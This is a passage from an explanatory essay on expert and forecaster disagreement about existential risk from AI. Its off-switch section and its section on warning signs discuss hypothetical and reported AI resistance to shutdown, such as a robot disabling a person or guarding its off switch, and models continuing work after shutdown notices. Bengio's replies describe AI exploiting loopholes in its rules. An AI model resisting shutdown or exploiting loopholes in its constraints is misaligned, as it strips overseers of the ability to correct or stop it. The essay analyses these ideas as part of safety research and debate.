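People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which a team at University College London put the open question "What worries you most about AI?" to over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries. The team concluded that the researchers were not preoccupied with existential threat. The two results are compatible, because it is easy to agree that researchers should be concerned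 about catastrophe when a survey suggests it, and people with other worries may not mention it unprompted.

### Whether sceptics just haven't heard the argument

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, compared with 70% among academics. (The study's abstract loosely describes the 21% who knew the term well or fairly well as the only ones who had heard of it.) The share who had at most heard the name was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem.

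People who knew AI safety terms were less sceptical. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, explaining the ideas could make people less sceptical.

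That inference is weak. The safety researchers probably knew the vocabulary and were already worried, so including them creates some of the correlation. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. Suppose seven of them were the safety researchers, none of whom thought people could always turn AIs off, and the other 19 agreed that people could as often as those who didn't know the term. The combined figure would be 30%, even though learning the term had changed nobody's mind. The actual figure was 15%, but the remaining difference is only about four people.

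Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who think the worry is silly. Or a third factor could explain both the reading and the worry. Field cites a distinction by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. Someone with a taste for thought experiments is more likely to have come across instrumental convergence and to find it convincing.

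Knowing an argument's name is a poor measure of knowing the argument. Since 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge and 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14% accepted something like the argument's conclusion while barely knowing the term. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. For instance, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of how machines learn from data.

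*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another explanation. It argues that most machine-learning researchers have an unspoken sense that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise, rather than a confident belief that AGI will go well or is far off. This is one observer's impression, but if it is right, teaching these researchers a definition would do little, because they could find the argument interesting and still wait for the evidence.

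### Four short texts

The survey included a more direct test, in which Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts and then asked them to rate the nine statements again. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarising the worry about alignment. Another, from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave a vivid account of the near future. The third was *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an older warning mostly about other technologies. The control group read a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

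After reading the texts, people were slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no text raised concern significantly more than another. Readers rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, but a sceptic can find an essay reasonable without changing their mind.

Some readers objected to arguments that extend a trend into the future. One said that anybody with "a scientific brain" knows better than to extrapolate from a graph, and that the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. Another compared the reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI from the growth of computing power. A third saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These complaints suggest that a curve reaching AGI in a few years may not persuade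 technical people.

The experiment was too small to show that the texts had no effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. People's ratings also change for reasons unrelated to what they read. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the difference in average change between two groups of 22 has a standard error of 0.75 × √(1/22 + 1/22), or about 0.23 points. A real effect would need to be about 0.63 points, or 2.8 times the standard error, to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant.

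That is a large shift to expect from five minutes' reading. If a text moved one reader in five by one point, the average would shift by 0.2 points, and an experiment of this size would detect that only about one time in seven. The result does rule out the idea that a short, clear explanation immediately persuades most sceptics. It provides little evidence about longer exposure, such as the hour-long conversations that half of Gates's interviewees said had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

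### Design or emergence

Experts also disagree about whether AI is a tool or an agent when they argue in their own words. Koçak and colleagues studied 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's premises, including unspoken ones, and a third compared and merged the results. The researchers then formed 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, each pair from two different guests, and had the models look for claims that could not both be true.

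Few of the root disagreements were about values, but that may be because guests on a technology podcast don't talk about values much. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared what the two sides disagreed about with what they talked about. Value judgements made up about 17% of the premises but only 11% of the root disagreements. Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the premises and a much larger share of the root disagreements. The method can detect conflicts over values, which accounted for a third of the disagreements in the podcast's debate about AI companions.

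Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate on existential risk as one between design and emergence. One side holds that engineers design AI and so can anticipate and control its behaviour, while the other holds that its abilities and failures emerge from a process nobody fully foresees. Field's survey found a similar division between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent, although the two studies drew on very different material.

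The contrast is partly the researchers' interpretation, because they matched the two sides' arguments by hand, and the counts don't fit it neatly. Twelve pessimistic guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Optimists replied in only six arguments that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. More of their arguments, from ten guests, were that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Many optimists were therefore relying on timelines. An optimist who gives up the timelines argument still has to decide what a superintelligence would want, and might then adopt the design argument rather than start worrying.

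Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the models' later judgements about which disagreements were fundamental. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic arguments averaged 5.9 premises and optimistic ones 5.5, a small difference that makes it harder to explain sceptics' resistance by the number of steps alone.

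### The off switch

The simplest argument for the tool view is that people can turn a misbehaving machine off. The usual reply is that a machine with a goal has a reason to stop them. LeCun and Russell argued about this on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote an article dismissing fears of an AI takeover. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

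Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot has a button that switches off that person first. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so a robot that maximises its reward will press it. The same is true for any chance above zero, and the robot needs no survival instinct or wish to dominate.

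LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. He compared the worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. With the numbers above, a penalty of 10 for harming anyone would make pressing the button worth −9, and the robot would leave the person alone. LeCun added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers could add new terms to its objective when problems appeared. He also said that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack and that, as a last resort, people could build a second machine just to defeat the first.

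Zador thought even an extremely powerful robot would be unlikely to kill people to avoid being switched off, since it could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. In the example, a robot that locks the door to the switch harms nobody, incurs no penalty and gets its full reward of 1. A designer can penalise locking the door too, but only after thinking of it. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many such exceptions to list.

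LeCun and Russell drew opposite conclusions from Facebook's history of maximising clicks. LeCun said the company had stopped doing so years earlier, which showed that people can correct a bad objective. Russell said the episode showed that competent people do give powerful systems bad objectives. Both points are fair, but the dispute is about machines that might resist correction, which Facebook's software could not do.

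Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. If he was right, part of the disagreement was about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values. LeCun also thought the discussion was premature, and likened it to arguing about "the sex of angels", because nobody yet had even the beginnings of a design for such a machine.

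TurnTrout, the pen name of the AI researcher Alexander Turner, later reviewed the debate and often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but found it so confused that it might disorient a newcomer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later paper by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), points out a gap in the argument for worrying. Even if power is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents will seek it, let alone seek so much that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law, whereas Russell's robot presses the button because its only goal is coffee.

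In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the same reasoning to shutdown. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist being shut down in some situations. But he thinks nobody has shown that they would resist when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe and people had asked them to stop.

One of the arguments Thorstad criticises is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Given six assumptions, it proves that an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't account for the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to.

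A request to stop also gives an AI information, because the person urgently making it may know something the AI doesn't. Suppose continuing to work is normally worth 1 to the AI, being off is worth 0 and causing a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the AI thinks its work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, continuing is worth about 0.9. If the request raises that estimate to 1 in 100, continuing is worth about −9, and the AI should prefer to be off.

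This works only because the AI counts the catastrophe as a loss. An AI that placed no value on human survival would learn from the request only that somebody was about to stop it. Thorstad acknowledges that his opponents could assume such an AI, but says they need to argue for the assumption. Showing that AI won't always do what people want is not enough. His dog is not perfectly obedient either, he writes, "but he will not eat me". However, thousands of years of breeding made dogs safe to live with, and the two sides disagree about whether training will do the same for AI.

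Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to fill this gap with another theorem. An AI's training covers only some situations, so many sets of goals would fit its behaviour in training equally well. For each set that favours shutting down in a new situation, there are others that favour staying on, and their number grows with the number of alternatives to shutdown. If all the sets are equally likely, the AI will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because current systems learn general ideas such as theft. An AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes is therefore unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

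Thorstad is right that the theorem depends on an implausible assumption, but some of his own evidence is weak too. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, an example taken from Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can understand what people mean, which counts against stories about machines that take instructions absurdly literally. But a much more capable system might behave differently when acting for itself, and as Thorstad notes, one that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

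Researchers are still looking for a dependable way to switch AI off, and the solutions they propose have drawbacks. One team trained simple agents in a grid world to have no preference between a long run and a short one, which removes a reason to resist being switched off. Thorstad objects that such agents ignore chances to do more good by running longer. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses the stranger proposal of making being turned off the AI's main goal. An AI with that goal might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure that it stayed off. LeCun expected a few simple terms in the objective to be enough, but this work suggests that choosing them is harder than he thought.

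The short version of each side's argument is no longer enough. "We can always turn it off" assumes that a capable system won't interfere. "It can't fetch the coffee if it's dead" explains why a system might interfere, but not why that reason would outweigh everything else it had learned to value, or how it would succeed against people determined to stop it. A sceptic who raises the off switch is asking about a system's motives and abilities, and an earlier date for AGI isn't evidence about either. It would be much more relevant if a capable system refused a clear, well-explained request to stop when something serious was at stake. Some recent models have kept working after being notified that they were about to be shut down, but in the test Thorstad examines most closely, they were solving maths problems and nobody was in danger.

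## Demonstrations and forecasting records as evidence

Many sceptics who distrust theoretical arguments about AI say they would take notice if a machine did something alarming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would have risen tenfold if METR had found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses this in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that the project's two groups seemed to agree about one way AI could cause a disaster. They disagreed about how likely anyone was to see evidence of it by 2030.

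### What the sceptics asked for

Events seem to have answered one of the project's questions, although a panel of experts makes the formal ruling. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would solve any of the Collatz conjecture, the open problems on David Hilbert's list, or the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*. The sceptics had said that such a success would make almost no difference to their estimate of the risk, so the proof is unlikely to persuade them.

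The sceptics also expected to learn little from laboratory examples of AI seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups how their forecasts of catastrophe would change if, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed papers showed AI models in different fields pursuing the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts. The sceptics' median would rise only from 0.10% to 0.15%. Gus, a sceptic, had already reviewed one such paper and thought more would follow, but concluded only that people would not trust AI to act as an agent. The concerned group's median would not change. Ume, a member of that group, thought such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate".

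The sceptics said they would react more strongly to events outside the laboratory. If AI swung a democratic election without anyone telling it to, their median forecast would reach at least 1%.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is twice as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as it is overall should double a person's forecast of catastrophe. A rise from 0.1% to 1% therefore means that the median sceptic thought the METR finding was ten times as likely in those futures as overall. For the four papers, the ratio was only 1.5, so sceptics expected published examples of bad behaviour to appear in many futures without a catastrophe.

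A sceptic therefore also cannot expect to be persuaded. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. If they name a demonstration that would change their mind this much, they must also think it probably won't happen.

The institute does not appear to have questioned the same eleven sceptics again since 2023. The best available evidence on whether people like them have changed their views comes from the larger tournament that led to most of this research, and from the panel the institute now surveys regularly.

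### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

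The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. Answers for later dates, such as 2100, would come too late to award prizes, so for those questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored higher the closer they came. Participants could also win prizes for explaining their reasoning in a way that improved other people's forecasts.

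Rose Hadshar, a researcher who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. A "catastrophe" here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
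| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. The two groups therefore disagree partly about when the danger will arrive, as the timelines view would predict.

A survey after the tournament tested that view more directly by asking participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Under this shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

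Even the rise in the superforecasters' estimate may be partly due to a change in wording. The earlier question was about extinction caused by AI, but the later one, as Hadshar quotes it, did not name a cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same figure they gave after assuming AGI.

Participants could have earned money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Critics quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues complained that discussion faded over the months and that few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning. The institute set up its 2023 project partly to answer such complaints, but its better-prepared participants hardly converged either.

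People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different views of how fragile the world is, which a demonstration by a machine is unlikely to change.

Superforecasters took the subject seriously despite their low forecasts. Participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when, at the end of the tournament, they allocated $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They seem to have thought that AI safety was underfunded compared with other causes, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as one caused by AI.

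### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

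| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
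| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four ratios between the columns suggests that the results favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. That figure is far too high, because it treats the results as four independent surprises when rapid progress in language models probably explains them all. If they count as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by between two and four to one. Even the experts had thought an Olympiad gold medal unlikely, giving it less than a one-in-eleven chance.

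The experts were also too optimistic about green technology, and by more than the superforecasters were. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 600,000 from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that they were optimistic about technology in general and happened to be closer to the truth about AI.

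Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. These results give some support to the sceptics' habit of expecting the world to change slowly, although they were wrong to expect slow change in AI.

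The institute then checked whether people who made more accurate short-term forecasts were more worried about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This also weakens an argument for the sceptics, which is that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts in 2022 gave lower estimates of the danger. The median estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, who numbered only five. These low figures would deserve extra weight if skill at predicting other people's forecasts were a sign of good judgement about the future. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have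 spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

The lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that foresight about AI is unrelated to concern. The resolved questions ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, so someone could predict AI progress well and still get an average score. But the missing correlation does make "the superforecasters were wrong about the Olympiad" a poor argument for accepting the experts' estimate of extinction risk. The Olympiad result is a good reason to expect powerful AI earlier than the superforecasters did in 2022, but much weaker evidence about what goals such AI would have or whether people could stop it.

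Superforecasters may also have been slow to learn from their mistakes about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

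### Where the forecasters stand now

Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts in how important they expect AI to be. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's current project, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them in nine months.

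Superforecasters also expect AI to do serious harm. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters, experts and members of the public estimated the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. They thought it would most likely involve a cyberattack or an AI error in a system such as a power grid.

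These answers do not make the superforecasters "concerned" in the sense used in the 2023 project, because an accident that kills 50 people is very different from extinction. But campaigners would be wrong to assume that people with a low p(doom) think AI is harmless. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts on this question.

The same survey asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's summary gives the median forecast for experts only, so it does not show whether superforecasters have become more worried about such a catastrophe.

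| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The experts' forecasts for 2100 are five times higher in the rapid scenario, and panellists on both sides explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. This is the clearest support in these surveys for the idea that a nearer date makes AI more dangerous. However, both scenarios are imagined, and the rapid one involves much more capable AI as well as an earlier date.

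There is no sign that experts as a group have become more worried since 2022. The panel's estimate, which assumes rapid progress, is 10%. AI experts in the tournament gave 12% without assuming any particular rate of progress. The two groups contain different people, so the lower figure may not reflect a change in opinion. Still, AI beat most forecasts over those four years, so a rise would not have been surprising.

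Combining the two scenarios into a single estimate would require knowing how likely each one is, and the panel has not clearly given those probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute first described these scenarios in 2025, it asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would pick each one as the best description of 2030. It then reported their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Readers pointed out the difference, and the institute corrected the wording, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

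### Warning signs or contrived tests

The question about METR set a strict standard, requiring models to show all three abilities (copying themselves, gathering resources and resisting shutdown) in the real world or in tests that closely simulated it.

Some reports from 2026 offer partial evidence for the finding in the question, but none establishes it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model, and some members of the institute's panel took this as evidence that AI had crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some models have also kept working on maths problems after being told they were about to be shut down, which may be a sign of unintended goals. But a company can judge a model too risky to release without showing that it could survive on its own, and a model that keeps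 working after a warning has not thereby copied itself or acquired anything.

People concerned about AI risk can still see such behaviour as confirmation. They argued that a capable system would resist being switched off long before any system could try. Russell, for example, made this argument in 2019 about an imaginary robot that fetched coffee. When a theory's prediction starts to come true, even in a mild form, the theory deserves more credit.

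A sceptic can answer that the people running the tests went looking for this result. They choose the situation, the instructions and the model's options, and they can keep trying until something alarming happens. Suppose a model does something alarming once in every 1,000 runs, perhaps because it is imitating a story about a rogue AI. Testers who run it 5,000 times have a 99% chance of seeing this at least once. An account of one such run would sound frightening but would be weak evidence of what the model normally does.

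Rare behaviour can still matter. If the same model handled a million tasks a day, it would do something alarming about a thousand times a day. The sceptic's objection is a good reason to ask how often the behaviour occurs and whether it would occur in ordinary use, but not a reason to ignore the behaviour.

Sceptics may also distrust whoever announces the result, because an AI company that calls its own model dangerous is telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. But holding back a finished product costs the company money, so a warning accompanied by that decision is more believable than a press release alone.

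Companies that compete with AI, like those that sell it, have an interest in how people read these results. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI models could now forecast about as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. This is a fair point about the method, and the institute itself planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment could also lose business if machines can do the same work. People disagree about whether AI has matched humans at forecasting even though every forecasting question eventually has an answer, so they will probably find it much harder to agree on whether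 AI tried to escape.

People picture different events when they read the same description, which is part of the difficulty. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who already fears AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government that is trying to turn it off, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless case that only technically fits the description.

James, one of the sceptics, explained why even a "yes" from METR might not point to disaster. The models might only barely have the three abilities. They might be able to survive in the wild even though none were actually there, and the question did not require them to harm anyone or improve themselves. James also expected a "yes" to make people work harder on safety. Some concerned participants agreed with this last point. One of them, Zoe, would have been a bit less worried if evaluators were good enough to catch the behaviour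 by 2030.

Most of James's objections could guide the design of a more convincing test. It would need to show the abilities working together for some time in realistic conditions, with no instruction to escape or survive at all costs. The testers would need to report every run, including those where nothing happened, and rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the model misunderstanding the request to stop. A second team with no stake in the company would then repeat the work.

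Both sides would also have to accept the judges. In the 2023 project, researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group were to decide which evaluators counted. That might not satisfy a sceptic who thinks Open Philanthropy is already convinced of the danger. The organisers had a better idea for a question about AI regulation, which was to use a panel of experienced forecasters, half recommended by the sceptics and half by the concerned group.

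A fair test must also be able to reassure people. If METR reached no such conclusion by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall only from 25% to about 23%. Sceptics could reasonably complain that they are asked to raise their estimate tenfold after one result, while the concerned group would barely lower its own after the opposite result. The concerned group could reply that a few quiet years are weak evidence about the much more capable systems they expect later in the century.

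The more closely an experiment resembles a real escape, the more dangerous it is to run, so responsible evaluators will keep their models in simulations. A sceptic who will be persuaded only by an AI that has really escaped is asking for evidence that might arrive too late to be useful.

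## How researchers changed their minds

Surveys compare groups of people, and most experiments last a few minutes, but people who have publicly changed their minds about AI risk can describe a longer process and what they think caused it. The reason may be when they expect advanced AI to arrive, how quickly it will improve, what goals it will have or whether people can control it, though sometimes it concerns other people more than the AI itself.

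### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. As a teenager in the late 1990s, he thought it was at most a few decades away, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to build it. He believed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would understand better what is right, would find the true morality if there was one, and would act on it.

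In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he gave this up. He had started to plan, at first only as a fallback, for the possibility that there was no objective morality for the machine to find. Working out what such a machine would need convinced him that intelligence does not supply a goal by itself, and that a superintelligence would care about people only if its designers had first solved a hard technical problem. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued this ever since. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

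Yudkowsky expected superintelligence fairly soon both before and after he changed his mind. When he still thought it would be good, an early date gave him a reason to hurry, and better evidence for that date would only have encouraged him.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued publicly against donating to the Singularity Institute. One of his main objections was that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. By 2016 he was making AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then led.

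In 2016, Karnofsky attributed his change of mind mostly to what he had learned about experts. He had wondered for years why so few people who understood AI were worried, and had guessed that they had a good reason they weren't bothering to explain. The idea of AI as a tool seemed a likely one. He changed his view as he got to know machine-learning researchers, saw how they received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and heard about a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico, because they did not seem to have such a reason after all.

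In 2016 Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years, which helped him justify spending money on the problem straight away. But he would not have learned from a forecast why the experts were so calm.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best evidence for the timelines view. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and no longer thought so. Bengio recalls in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that he, like most researchers, had not expected anything as capable as ChatGPT for decades.

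Bengio was already discussing the argument about misaligned goals with Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell in 2019, more than three years before he began to warn the public. Since the argument was not new to him, the arrival of ChatGPT plausibly explains why he started to act on it. He has also described a personal obstacle, which is that researchers find it painful to believe their life's work could be harmful.

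Hinton's second reason was that, after years of trying to make computers learn more like brains, he came to suspect that they already learned better. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different material and then share what they learn by combining their settings, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. Hinton also noticed that the largest language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but stored far more facts than any person knows. If he is right, machines will not stop at human level, whether they reach it in 2030 or 2080.

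Hinton's published estimates of the danger are hard to compare over time. Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. They also quote an April 2024 estimate in which he put the existential threat at more than 50%, but as quoted, that estimate has no time frame.

### Bengio's answers to sceptics

About a year after he first spoke out, Bengio replied to the arguments he kept hearing, including in many debates with his friend LeCun. He grouped the replies by what the sceptic believes. These seven bear most directly on the case for concern.

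| What the sceptic believes | Bengio's reply |
|---|---|
| AGI is impossible or centuries away | What counts is what AI can do, and "true intelligence" or consciousness is beside the point |
| AGI is decades away | Nobody can be sure of that, and laws and treaties may themselves take decades |
| AI will reach human level and stop there | Matching the best AI researchers would be enough to speed up progress enormously |
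| Superintelligent AI will be kind | Nobody knows how to ensure this, and an AI that wants to survive has a reason to control people |
| Companies will build only safe AI | Safety and profit can conflict, and a clever system finds loopholes |
| Delay would cost too many benefits | A longer life is a poor bargain if the price is a risk of everyone dying |
| Talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms | Democracies can discuss more than one problem at a time |

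Only the first two objections are mainly about when AGI will arrive, and Bengio answers the second by arguing that preparation is slow, not by insisting on an early date. So although his own forecast had moved by decades, the arguments he chose mostly do not depend on that forecast.

Bengio's third reply is that a trained model can run as many copies at once, so an AI as good as the best human researchers could do the work of hundreds of thousands of researchers who never stop, possibly all inside one company. He thinks the feedback loop of self-improvement could then lead from AGI to superintelligence within months. The belief that AI will always lack some human abilities doesn't answer this argument unless one of those abilities is essential to AI research.

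The reply about loopholes is aimed at people who trust engineers to add the right safeguards, as LeCun did in 2019. Suppose a company gives an AI a main goal and a list of things it must not do. The list is in ordinary language, so it only approximates what people find unacceptable. The problem arises when the AI can't reach its goal while obeying every reasonable reading of the list. It then has to search for a reading that lets it reach the goal, much as corporate lawyers look for a way round a law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence.

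He also argues that an AI could try to survive simply because somebody gave it that goal, a possibility that sceptics of instrumental convergence should consider. A small minority of people would welcome AI rulers, and one of them might give an AI that goal on purpose. LeCun's point that sensible engineers have no reason to build such a drive does not apply to them.

All of these replies depend on a claim about who has the burden of proof. Bengio says nobody can demonstrate a method for reliably controlling even current systems, and that with stakes this high, people need very strong evidence before they decide not to worry. LeCun could answer that nobody can prove a safety method works on a machine nobody has designed. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2019, because companies have since built general-purpose systems on which they can test such methods.

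### The converts of 2026

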